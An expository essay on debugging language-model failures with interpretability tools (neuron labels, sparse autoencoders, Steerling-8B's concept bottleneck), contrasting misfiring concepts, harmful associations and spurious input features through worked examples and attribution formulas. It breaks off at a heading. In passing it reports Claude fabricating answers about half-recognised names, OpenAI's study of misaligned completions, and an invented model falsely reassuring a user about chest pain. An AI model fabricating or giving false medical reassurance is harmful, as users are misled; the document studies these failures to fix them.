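# Debugging language-model failures: telling harmful learned concepts from spurious input features

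## Model failures, internal concepts and the tools that show them

A language model is a neural network that produces text by estimating which piece of text fits at a given place. Training on a large body of documents adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it can do this. A failure is an output that is wrong, harmful or unwanted by a standard stated in advance, and debugging means finding its source. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a faulty result to a line of code. Nobody wrote a language model's weights, so engineers have mostly worked from outside the model. They collect examples of the bad behaviour and write better answers. Then they train the model further and check whether the behaviour has gone, which can work without anyone learning what caused it.

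Another approach uses tools that show which concepts were active inside the model while it computed its answer to a given prompt. A concept here is a unit of meaning that people can name, such as "arithmetic", "sarcasm" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", and that corresponds to something inside the model (a direction, a group of neurons, a variable). If the tool is accurate, an engineer can see how the model interpreted the prompt.

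### Three possible origins of a bad output

In the post *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026), Guide Labs, the developer of the language model Steerling-8B, presents its own debugging tools. It gives the example of a model that responds to a harmless prompt by reciting a stranger's private phone number. Guide Labs distinguishes three possible causes: something in the prompt may have triggered the output, the model may be reproducing a memorised training document, or it may be expressing a learned concept.

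Each answer suggests a different repair. A user can reword the prompt, but that doesn't help the next user. A developer can remove a document and retrain, at some expense, or weaken a concept with the right tools. But a failure can have more than one of these origins. Steinhardt's conference talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes AI systems as a pipeline from training data through learned representations to behaviour. In this view, a document put the phone number into the weights, some internal state carried it, and the prompt brought it out. The engineer needs to know which of these would have to change for the failure to disappear, and whether the same change would help with other prompts.

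Training data are the hardest of the three to establish as the cause of a failure. The March post describes tracing an output to the specific documents "that shaped it". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report on the same model, makes a narrower claim. The method retrieves the training passages that most resemble the output in the model's representation, and Guide Labs explicitly does not claim that those passages caused it. A web page on smoke bombs will resemble an answer on smoke bombs whether or not the model learned anything from that page. Evidence about the prompt and learned concepts can be more direct, because an engineer can change either one and run the model again.

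### Tokens, hidden states and logits

Before a language model receives text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) show the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st" split into eight tokens. The first word becomes "Sub" and "missions", and the last becomes "1" and "st". Two ways of writing the same thing can therefore reach the model as quite different input.

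The model looks up a learned list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the open Meta model that Choi and colleagues studied, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model mixes information from other positions in the text into each list. The list at one position after a given layer is called the hidden state. It summarises the token and its context, so "bank" has different hidden states after "river" and after "savings".

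After the last layer the model scores every token in the vocabulary. Each vocabulary token *y* has its own learned list of numbers, *W<sub>y</sub>*, as long as the hidden state *h*. The score of the token, its logit, is the dot product of the two lists:

*ℓ<sub>y</sub>* = *h* · *W<sub>y</sub>*

To compute it, one multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The model converts the logits into probabilities and chooses the next token from these, then repeats the procedure with the longer text. (Steerling-8B departs from this in one respect. It fills in masked positions within a block of text, several at a time, but its logits have the same form.)

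Suppose, as an invented example, that the hidden state is (2, 1) and the lists for "Paris" and "London" are (1, 3) and (3, −2). The logits are then 5 and 4, so "Paris" leads. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises "Paris" to 6 and "London" to 7, so "London" now leads. If the model has come to use the direction (1, 0) for some idea during training, such as British affairs, then that concept is a direction in the sense that adding more of it to the hidden state raises the scores of the tokens that go with it.

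The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that real models work this way. The idea predates today's systems. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) cites 2013 work on Word2Vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers. Arithmetic on these lists captured meaning, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sets out a version for language models, in which a concept's strength is how far the hidden state extends along the concept's direction. In this version, the same direction can be used to detect the concept and to change it.

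It is unclear how many concepts are represented as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or the vast majority are. Directions may also overlap, because a model can represent more concepts than its hidden state has numbers by letting many directions share the same space, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for concept directions as overwhelming, but warns that a direction recovered from a limited set of examples may include other concepts that happened to occur in them. The weak form is enough to explain a single failure, provided the concept at fault has a direction. But an engineer who finds nothing suspicious on the display needs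 something much closer to the strong form to conclude that there was nothing to find.

### Three instruments and their labels

The simplest tool uses parts that the model already has. Each layer contains a sub-network with thousands of units called neurons, and each neuron has a numerical value, called its activation, at every token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 of these neurons, and a person could make no sense of a table of their activations. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce therefore had AI models write a description of each neuron after Meta had finished training the model.

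Choi and colleagues ran chat transcripts and web pages through the model and kept the excerpts in which a given neuron's activation was most extreme. An explainer model, adapted from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read ten to twenty of these excerpts with the active words marked and proposed a description, repeating this 25 times for each neuron. Another model then used each description alone to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on other excerpts, and the description that gave the best predictions became the label. Activations can be negative or positive, so each neuron has a label for each extreme. In one example, a neuron has its lowest values in text about the Pacific Northwest and its highest in text that mentions the eastern Sierra or the east coast. Transluce's interface, Monitor, shows users which neurons contributed to an answer, along with their descriptions, and groups related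 neurons into clusters. Since the labels come from extreme cases, they may describe moderate activations poorly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this kind of labelling for neurons and other model parts.

Single neurons often activate on several unrelated topics. Researchers try to get around this by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find directions in a model's hidden states instead. An SAE is a second, much simpler network trained on the hidden states of a finished model, whose own weights do not change. The first half of the SAE turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, and training penalises it for leaving many of them above zero. The second half rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero number. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many directions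 at once, the SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and needs only a few of them to rebuild any one hidden state.

Each item in this dictionary is called a latent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) fitted three dictionaries to the middle layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The residual is the part of the hidden state that the active latents do not reconstruct.

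No one tells an SAE which concepts to look for, so its latents, too, are named only after training. Templeton and colleagues inspected the texts that activated a latent most strongly, partly by eye and partly with the help of Claude models, and named what the texts had in common. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for viewing and steering model internals, has a page for each latent. One page has the label "phrases related to surveillance and monitoring". It also lists the tokens whose logits the latent raises most (including "monitoring" and "tracking"), the tokens whose logits it lowers (including "Tolkien"), and the share of tokens on which it is active (0.020%). Another page credits its label to GPT-4o-mini. The token lists and the percentage are measurements, but the label is an interpretation by a person or a model, and a hurried reader can easily mistake it for a measurement.

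With a concept bottleneck, developers name the concepts before they train the model, not afterwards. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers. The network first computes a set of named concepts and then makes its prediction from them. Guide Labs built a bottleneck into a language model with 8 billion parameters. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company describes the model as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human-understandable concepts and to training data.

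To create the labels, Guide Labs had an existing language model, Mistral-Small, attach short free-form tags to 44 million passages. Guide Labs then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged those that meant nearly the same. This process produced over 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a one-sentence description written by Mistral-Small. People checked a sample of the concepts. A smaller model labelled the whole training corpus with these concepts, passage by passage, and Steerling-8B learned to predict both the text and the labels. The labels apply to whole passages and don't identify which word carries the concept, so even here the model's own training determined exactly where each concept becomes active.

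In the finished model, the bottleneck sits between the last layer and the logits. It expresses the hidden state as a sum of the named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones, and a residual. Because the unnamed concepts and the residual also contribute to the logits, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates the constraint when it describes this as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. The unnamed concepts can be named only after training, much like SAE latents. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some that the developer identified this way, such as British spelling and the word "you" across six languages.

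For the question "Should I put all my savings into one stock?", the Steerling display lists the concepts "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and, less obviously, "Second-Person Address". It ranks them by attribution, an estimate of how much each contributed to the answer. A concept can have a high activation without having a high attribution.

### Suppression and steering

An engineer who doubts what a display shows can test it by suppressing a concept, which means lowering or removing the concept's activation while the model runs. If the model then gives a good answer instead of a bad one, the engineer has a reason to suspect that concept.

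Steering means adding a concept's direction to the hidden state to push the output toward the concept, or subtracting it to push the output away. Templeton and colleagues steer by holding a latent at an artificially high or low value, whereas Guide Labs adds the concept's direction at a series of layers.

### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" is confusing in this literature because it can mean either a property of the input text, such as a name, a date format or a stray comma, or something inside the model. Templeton and colleagues call the units of their SAE "features". Choi and colleagues define a feature as any function from the model's representation to a number, which also includes neurons. Guide Labs writes of "input features" that affect the output and, a few pages later, of the sparse "features" that an SAE finds. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, uses "feature",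 "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably.

The word "feature" is ambiguous in a way that matters for debugging. "The model relied on a spurious feature" may mean that an irrelevant word in the prompt changed the answer, or that the model has learned an internal direction that it should not use. Engineers need to tell these two diagnoses apart.

Some papers now distinguish "feature" from "latent". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as something the SAE has learned, as opposed to a feature of the data. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for the concept the model operates on and "latent" for the SAE direction that may or may not encode it. Below, "input feature" always means a property of the text, and anything inside the model is called a neuron, a latent or a concept. Many papers call the running hidden state the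 "residual stream", but "residual" on its own means only the part of that state that the listed concepts leave unexplained.

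## What separates a bad concept from a spurious input feature

Suppose a display shows an unexpected concept behind a wrong answer. The prompt may have activated the concept without being about it, or the prompt may be about the concept, and the concept pushes the model toward an answer that the concept does not support. The display can look the same in both cases because it shows only how active the concept was and how much it contributed to the answer.

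### Two links between the prompt and the answer

To tell these cases apart, one can cut the path from prompt to output at the concept. The text activates the concept, and the concept then moves the scores of the possible answers. Guide Labs traces the same chain in its own design, from input tokens to concept activations to output tokens. Between concept and output, the chain is plain arithmetic. A concept *c* with activation *a<sub>c</sub>* and direction *v<sub>c</sub>* adds this amount to the logit of a token *y*:

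*a<sub>c</sub>* × (*v<sub>c</sub>* · *W<sub>y</sub>*)

The choice between a wrong answer and the right one depends on the difference between their logits, which is the wrong answer's lead. Subtracting one logit from the other gives:

lead = sum over all concepts of (*a<sub>c</sub>* × *w<sub>c</sub>*) + *r*

Here *w<sub>c</sub>* is the concept's weight, *v<sub>c</sub>* · (*W*<sub>wrong</sub> − *W*<sub>right</sub>), and *r* is what the residual adds to the lead. If the lead is positive, the model gives the wrong answer a higher score than the right one. The weights do not change after training, so for a given pair of answers, a new prompt can change only the activations and the residual.

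Steerling-8B's concepts sit after the last layer, so nearly all of the model's computation happens between the text and the concept, and very little between the concept and the output. With an SAE on a middle layer, more of the computation comes after the latent. Later layers can then use the same latent differently in different prompts, so an engineer has to measure its effect on the output for each prompt.

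Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, made the same distinction for classifiers that add up weighted concepts. They pointed out that earlier methods repaired either the concepts or the weights and assumed the other was correct. In their procedure, an engineer first checks whether the model has enough good concepts to determine the right answer, then corrects the weights if it does or the concepts if it doesn't. They did not report an experiment showing that the procedure works.

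### Misfires and harmful associations

A concept misfires when it is activated by text that does not carry its meaning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses the word for a fault in the company's Claude models. By default, Claude replies that it has too little information to answer. A concept for known entities inhibits this default, so Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown Michael Batkin. When Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the known-entity concept may still activate, and Claude then makes up an answer. The concept's effect on the output is correct here, since Claude should answer when it does know the person.

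A harmful association is a learned link through which a concept pushes the model toward an output it does not justify. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of snow, which is useful for recognising winter but irrelevant to whether a picture shows a wolf. A classifier that treats snow as evidence for wolves may detect snow correctly and still give the wrong answer, because the weight connecting snow to wolves is wrong. Deleting the concept would remove that weight, but also the legitimate one connecting snow to winter.

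Whether an activation counts as a misfire depends on the concept's description, which Guide Labs treats in its technical report as part of the concept, along with the variable in the model. The report gives the example of a variable described as "sports" that also carries information about gender. If this variable were active in an article about women in banking, an engineer would record a misfire of "sports", although the description might be what needs correcting.

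Two other cases fit neither definition. A concept the model needed may have stayed inactive, so its support for the right answer is missing from the sum. This is easy to overlook on a display that ranks the active concepts. The failure may also come from the residual, in which case no listed concept accounts for it. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar situation in classifiers. If all the concept values are correct and the answer is still wrong, either the concepts are insufficient for the task or the part of the model that uses them relies on something like a spurious correlation.

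Steinmann and colleagues also show that a few wrong concept values can cause many classification errors. Their program selected bird photographs that resembled earlier mistakes. On these, the classifier got 86.4% of the concept values right but identified the species in only 5.0% of the photographs. When the program reused corrections from the earlier mistakes, the figures rose to 99.0% and 88.7%. The initial species accuracy was so low partly because the program had selected likely errors, and the corrections came from existing labels rather than from human users. Still, most of these failures must have come from the step that predicts concepts from the picture, because the program did not change the rest of the classifier.

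A spurious input feature is a property of the text that changes the output although it is irrelevant to the right answer. It is the start of the path from input to output, not another fault on this list, and it can act through a misfire, a harmful association or the residual. An engineer may therefore find a spurious input feature and a bad concept in the same failure.

### Rewording and suppression

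In the rewording test, the engineer rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, then checks the concept's activation. If the activation stays about the same, the original wording did not cause it. If it drops, something in the original wording had activated the concept.

An engineer can also do the reverse and add a surface cue to text that lacks the meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran both tests on SAE latents that appeared to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated step-by-step reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into text without reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of the latents became active. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified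 each latent by the strongest effect, which tends to raise these percentages.

For the remaining latents, Ma and colleagues had a language model write counterexamples. Some were passages that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and others were paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the meaning but suppressed the activation. None of the latents tracked reasoning reliably through all of these tests.

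Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such misfires in SAEs. They model the hidden state during reasoning as a sum of two parts. One is a fixed direction for a cue, such as the word "wait". The other varies from passage to passage across *k* − 1 further directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. SAE training includes a penalty of strength λ for using latents. Ma and colleagues prove that the SAE's code retains, on average, at most this share of the varied part's squared length:

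√(2/π) × *e*<sup>−*u*²/2</sup> / *u*, where *u* = λ√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

Here *b* is the size of the varied part. If λ equals *b*, the limit is about 5.4% for 16 directions and less than 0.01% for 64. The cue is much easier to retain because it needs only one direction. This is a simplified model of an ideal SAE, which Ma and colleagues use to motivate their experiments, but it explains how a latent can separate reasoning from other text almost perfectly and still be a detector for "wait".

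In the suppression test, the engineer leaves the prompt unchanged and sets the concept's activation to zero. In Steerling-8B, the engineer also has to keep the residual at its old value, because recomputing it would restore the suppressed concept. Suppressing other concepts gives a useful comparison. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a similar control for an image classifier, although the researchers raised activations instead of suppressing them. They raised the concepts present in each image, and then an equal number of mismatched ones. The improvement depended on raising the concepts that were present.

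Suppression can repair a misfire and a harmful association equally well, so a successful repair doesn't show which one caused the failure. A concept's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight, and suppression makes that product zero in either case. For example, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* corrects a wrong prediction for the text "a sign that says barbershop" by setting "barbershop" to zero. The concept may have been wrongly active, since a sign is not a shop, or it may have been rightly active, since the text does mention a barbershop, but had too much weight. The same ambiguity applies to Guide Labs' March post, which suppresses concepts that were active during harmful outputs and reports no rewording test.

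If the correct activation is known, the engineer can put in that value instead of zero. Koh and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). On a set of knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the prediction error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) reports similar results for text, where correct values raised accuracy and random values lowered it. If such a correction fixes the answer, that suggests the fault is in the link between input and concept. But nobody has the correct values of 33,000 concepts for every token, so in a language model the engineer usually has to reword the prompt instead.

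The two tests should give these results:

| Fault | Reword the prompt, keep its meaning | Suppress the concept, keep the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Misfire caused by the wording | The activation falls | The answer improves |
| Harmful association | The activation stays, and so does the wrong answer | The answer improves |
| Needed concept inactive | The missing concept may become active | Suppressing a rival concept may help, and so may raising the missing one |
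| Failure carried by the residual | Either result is possible | Suppressing the listed concepts does not help |

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, although real models have made errors of this type. A prompt asks, "Which number is larger, (A) 9.8 or (B) 9.11?" The right answer is A, but the model answers B. The display shows the concept "dates and verses" with an activation of 0.8 and a weight of 2.5. This makes some sense, since 9.11 comes after 9.8 if the numbers are dates or Bible verses. The concept "decimal numbers" contributes −0.9 to B's lead, and the residual contributes −0.3:

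lead of B = (0.8 × 2.5) − 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.8

The engineer suppresses "dates and verses", and the lead becomes −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2. The model now answers A. So the wrong answer depended on this concept, but the engineer still doesn't know why the concept was active.

Next, the engineer restores the concept and rewords the question as "Which number is larger, (A) nine and eight tenths or (B) nine and eleven hundredths?" The letters stay the same so that the leads remain comparable. Suppose that the activation falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes:

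lead of B = (0.2 × 2.5) − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.7

The model answers A, and the cause was a misfire. The spurious input feature is the number format.

If the activation stays at 0.8, the lead is still +0.8 and the engineer can rule out the surface form. The engineer can then check whether the prompt involves dates or verses. If the question came up in a conversation about the Bible, the concept is relevant and the fault is in its weight. If the prompt contains no dates or verses, the concept is misfiring on something the rewording preserved, such as these particular numbers, and the engineer could try other numbers.

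In practice, rewording will change more than one activation. If "dates and verses" stays at 0.8 but the new wording doubles the contribution of "decimal numbers" to −1.8, the lead becomes 2.0 − 1.8 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the model answers A even though the suspected concept is as active as before. An engineer who looked only at the answer would wrongly diagnose a misfire.

A missing concept can be just as misleading. Suppose that "dates and verses" contributes only +0.5, "decimal numbers" is inactive, and the residual still contributes −0.3, for a lead of +0.2. Suppressing "dates and verses" lowers the lead to −0.3 and corrects the answer, so the engineer may well stop there. But if "decimal numbers" had made its usual contribution of −0.9, the lead would have been −0.7 without any suppression.

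### Hard cases

A model might read a short biography, correctly identify the person as a woman, and therefore guess "nurse" when she is a surgeon. Researchers have set up experiments of this kind. The gender concept is activating correctly, because the text does indicate that the person is a woman. Rewording the biography without changing its meaning would preserve her gender, so the wrong guess should persist. By the definitions above, this is a harmful association. But the word "she" is also a spurious input feature if gender has no bearing on the right answer.

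Gender can improve a statistical guess about a stranger's profession, because some professions employ more women than others. But it should not affect the answer if the task is to identify the profession from the work that the biography describes. The engineer therefore needs to state what the model is supposed to do before calling the association harmful.

Another difficulty is that a surface cue has an effect only because training gave it one. In one version of the bird dataset, Steinmann and colleagues put a small coloured patch in the corner of every training picture, using the same colour for every picture of a species, and left the patch out of the test pictures. A coloured patch has no inherent connection to a species, so any influence it has on the classifier must come from training. This doesn't make every spurious input feature a bad concept, because training produces both links,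 including the one from text to concept. A user who typed "9.11" did nothing wrong, since a misfire is as much a learned fault as a harmful association is.

Rewording can also change the meaning by accident. If the engineer writes "nine eleven" for 9.11, the new prompt introduces a date that the original did not mention. The original question might also have been about software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8, and "nine and eleven hundredths" excludes that reading. The activation of "dates and verses" would then fall because the new question is clearer, which would not be evidence of a misfire.

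To guard against this, the engineer can use several rewordings and ask someone who has not seen the activations whether they all have the same right answer. How the engineer chose the rewordings also matters. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the language model wrote paraphrases specifically to suppress the activation. The results therefore show that the activation can fall while the meaning stays the same, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary text.

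### A difference in kind or a choice of where to look

It is debatable whether misfires and harmful associations are different kinds of fault. One reason to distinguish them is that they lead to different expectations about other prompts. If "dates and verses" misfires on the number format, the model should also have trouble with prices and measurements in that format, but answer questions about real dates correctly. If the concept has a harmful association, the trouble should appear wherever people discuss dates, however they write them. The two faults also call for different kinds of correction, as Bontempelli and colleagues argue. Lowering the weight of "dates and verses" would hide the misfire, but might make the model worse at judging which of two dates is later.

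The same paper contains the best argument against the distinction. Bontempelli and colleagues see no substantial difference between a model's output and one of its concepts, because the model has to compute both. The step from text to concept can therefore contain another concept. For example, an earlier layer might have a concept for "two numbers with a point between them", which the prompt activates correctly and which then pushes the model toward "dates and verses". What looked like a wrongly activated concept would then be a harmful association at an earlier stage.

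The diagnosis of the biography can change in the same way. In a model like Steerling-8B, earlier layers may already have turned "she" into an activation of "nursing". The display would then show "nursing" misfiring, since the text is about surgery, and the gender concept might contribute almost nothing directly. Changing only a concept's description can also change the diagnosis. If Anthropic had described its concept as "familiar name" instead of "known entity", its activation on a familiar name would be correct, and the fault would lie in the link through which the concept inhibits the default refusal.

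Sometimes neither link is at fault on its own. Koh and colleagues trained one model to predict its concepts and its final answer jointly, with little emphasis on getting the concepts right. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the error, probably because the rest of the model had adapted to the inaccurate values. Each link was wrong by the concept's description, but the two worked better together than when only the concepts were corrected.

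These arguments show that one can't say whether a failure was a misfire until one has chosen a concept, its description and its place in the model, but they don't show that the answer is arbitrary after that. For "dates and verses" at the last layer, the two diagnoses predict different results when the engineer rewords the prompt, and only one prediction can be right. Bad concepts and spurious features therefore differ in where the fault lies relative to a chosen concept, which is enough to guide a repair even though it isn't a difference in kind.

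Penalising a model for using a bad concept does not guarantee that the repair will last. Bontempelli and colleagues imagine an image classifier that can learn only two concepts for its positive class. Half of the positive pictures contain a green circle and the other half a pink triangle, but all of them contain an irrelevant yellow square. The classifier learns the square as its first concept. If the developers penalise it for this, it can learn the square again as its second. To prevent this, they would need to penalise every concept that resembles the square, wherever it appears.

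### The 2020 division of bugs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) divides the bugs of image classifiers and similar models by their source. Data contamination is a defect in the training data, such as wrong labels or a spurious correlation. Model contamination is a defect in the model's parameters, for example when a bug in the code resets some of the weights. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input to the finished model, such as a type of picture that wasn't in the training data.

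Julius Adebayo later co-founded Guide Labs, and the three origins in the company's March post (the prompt, the training data and a learned concept) resemble this older list, but the categories differ. In the 2020 list, a learned association was a data bug, and a model bug was something closer to an accident. The newer list has a separate category for what the model learned, which includes both misfires and harmful associations.

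The standard example from 2020 is a set of training pictures in which all birds appear against a blue sky. Adebayo and colleagues built a version with birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The trained classifier could label the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. They correctly classed this as data contamination, because the fault came from the pictures. But the classifier might have a "sky" concept with too much weight for birds, or a "bird" concept that wrongly activates on the sky, and the category doesn't distinguish between these.

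Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier's answer. The methods did pick out the background, but people made less use of this than one might expect. 54 participants rated a dog-breed classifier's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. With two of the three explanation methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third, integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. For other bugs, participants based their ratings mostly on whether the predicted breed was right.

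Adebayo and colleagues warned that their categories might not fit bugs caused by a combination of factors. The number-format misfire is one such bug. The model learned from its training data to connect the format with dates, its weights store that connection, and an ordinary prompt activates it.

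## Whether an active concept caused the output

The invented example about 9.8 and 9.11 listed a weight for every concept. An SAE on a middle layer has no such fixed list, so the engineer has only the activations, and the most active latent may not be the cause of the output. For example, a question about running will strongly activate a concept for exercise whatever the model answers. If that concept raises the score of the right answer as much as that of the wrong one, it does not contribute to the error.

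*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a limitation of earlier work at OpenAI. Researchers there had compared a model before and after harmful further training and selected the latents whose activations differed most. They then steered the model with each selected latent and had another language model grade the results. Steering with every latent would have taken too much compute, but the latents with the largest activation differences need not cause the behaviour, so the shortlist could miss the ones that mattered most. The comparison also required a well-behaved version of the same model. The newer method needs only the faulty model and ranks latents by attribution.

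### Replacing a latent with its average

The method approximates an experiment that an engineer could run on one latent at a time. Take a prompt and the bad completion that the model gave, and compute the log-loss *L*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that completion. A lower loss means a more probable completion. At one token of the prompt, measure how far the hidden state *h* extends along the latent's direction *v*. This is the projection *p* = *h* · *v*, if *v* has length one. Now replace *p* with *p̄*, its average over a large set of prompts, leave the rest of the hidden state alone, and run the later layers again. The change in the loss is:

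Δ*L* = *L*(*p̄*) − *L*(*p*)

If the loss rises, the completion has become less probable, so the latent was supporting it. Researchers call this procedure mean ablation.

OpenAI typically uses SAEs with about two million latents, and each would need its own run through the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimate the result from the slope of the loss. Let *s* be the gradient along the latent, meaning the rate at which *L* changes as *p* increases. A single backward pass, the same calculation that models use in training, gives the gradient *g* of the loss for the whole hidden state, and *s* = *g* · *v* then follows for every latent at once. A straight line with this slope approximates the loss near *p*:

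*L*(*p̄*) ≈ *L*(*p*) + *s* × (*p̄* − *p*)

Subtracting *L*(*p*) from both sides and reversing the bracket gives the attribution:

*δ* = −*s* × (*p* − *p̄*)

The attribution is the negative gradient of the loss along the latent, multiplied by the latent's activation above its average. The gradient is negated because increasing a latent that supports the completion lowers the loss, which makes its gradient negative.

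Suppose a user asks whether to worry about chest pain after a run, and the model answers that such pain is always harmless. The table gives invented values for four latents at one token of the prompt.

| Latent | Gradient | Activation above average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False reassurance" | −0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| "Exercise" | −0.02 | 6 | 0.12 |
| "Sarcasm" | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Medical caution" | +0.5 | −2 | 1.0 |

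The concept "exercise" is three times as far above its average as "false reassurance", but has about an eighth of the attribution. If the estimates are right, returning "false reassurance" to its average would cut the completion's probability to about 37% (*e*<sup>−1</sup>) of its current value, and returning "exercise" to its average would cut it to about 89%.

A ranking of active concepts would miss the case in the last row. "Medical caution" would have made the answer less likely, but it was less active than usual, and its low activity gets as much attribution as the presence of "false reassurance". This kind of attribution only works for concepts that are often present to some degree. A rare concept adds almost nothing to the average, so its absence from one prompt gets almost no attribution.

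Using the average as a baseline also affects what counts as a cause. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses zero instead when only a single input is available. Suppose a latent has a gradient of −0.5 and an activation of 6 on this prompt, compared with 5.5 on average. Its attribution is 0.25 measured from the average and 3 measured from zero. The attribution from zero estimates whether the answer depended on the concept at all, while the attribution from the average estimates whether this prompt's unusual amount of it mattered. If a harmful concept is active on nearly every prompt, and the engineer takes the average from that same model, the concept's attribution will be small even though it does a lot of damage.

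Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the projection of the hidden state on a latent's direction in place of the latent's activation in the SAE. This is simpler, but the two can differ because the directions of latents overlap. Suppose one latent has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8), and only the second is active, with a strength of 5. The hidden state is then (3, 4), and its projection on the first direction is 3, although the first latent is inactive. When diagnosing a single failure, some of the attribution given to one latent can therefore belong to others with overlapping directions.

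They also average the attributions over the prompt's tokens. In a 20-token prompt, a latent with an attribution of 1.0 at one token and zero elsewhere averages 0.05, so it ranks below a latent with 0.12 at every token. Averaging is useful for finding a concept behind a general tendency, but an engineer who suspects that a single word triggered the failure should look at the attributions token by token.

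### A bad and a good completion of the same prompt

A bad completion is probable largely for reasons that apply to acceptable completions too, such as being in the right language, keeping to the topic, and giving advice when the user asked for it. Latents for these features can have high attributions. To filter these latents out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing choose prompts that lead to the bad behaviour only some of the time. They sample until they have a bad and an acceptable completion of the same prompt, compute the attributions for each, and take the difference.

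In a model that reads from left to right, later text cannot change the hidden states of earlier tokens. The activations on the prompt are therefore identical for the two completions, and so are the averages. The whole difference comes from the gradients:

*δ*<sub>bad</sub> − *δ*<sub>good</sub> = −(*s*<sub>bad</sub> − *s*<sub>good</sub>) × (*p* − *p̄*)

In the chest-pain example, a fifth latent for "giving advice" might be 2 above its average and have a gradient of −0.6 for both completions. Its attribution on the bad completion is 1.2, more than that of "false reassurance", but its attribution on the good completion is also 1.2, so the difference is zero. "False reassurance" makes the good completion, which tells the user to see a doctor, less likely. If its gradient for that completion is +0.3, its attribution there is −0.6 and the difference is 1.6.

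Subtracting one completion's log-loss from the other's gives the log-odds between them, so returning "false reassurance" to its average should cut the odds of the bad answer against the good one to about a fifth (*e*<sup>−1.6</sup>). When each completion is a single token, the log-odds are the difference between the two tokens' logits. The contrast therefore estimates the same product of activation and weight as in the example about 9.8 and 9.11, except that the activation is measured from its average and nobody can read the latent's weight directly from the model.

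Real pairs of completions also differ in ways unrelated to the fault, such as length, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the differences over many prompts and pairs. They also recommend using completions sampled from the model itself. In both their case studies, the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 with the largest activation differences.

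Because the design holds the input fixed, it cannot show what in the input activated a latent. The "false reassurance" latent might be active because the user wrote "surely it's nothing", or because it misfires on questions about sport. The attribution measures only the link from concept to output, so it would be the same in both cases and cannot separate a misfire from a harmful association. To tell them apart, the engineer still has to reword the prompt or trace the latent's activation back to particular tokens.

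The prompt's activations don't explain why the model gave the bad answer on one occasion and the good answer on another, because they were the same both times. The answers differed because tokens were sampled randomly. The contrast can find a concept that changed the probability of the bad answer, but it can miss one that became active only after the model began writing, since the method examines only the prompt's tokens.

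### When the linear estimate fails

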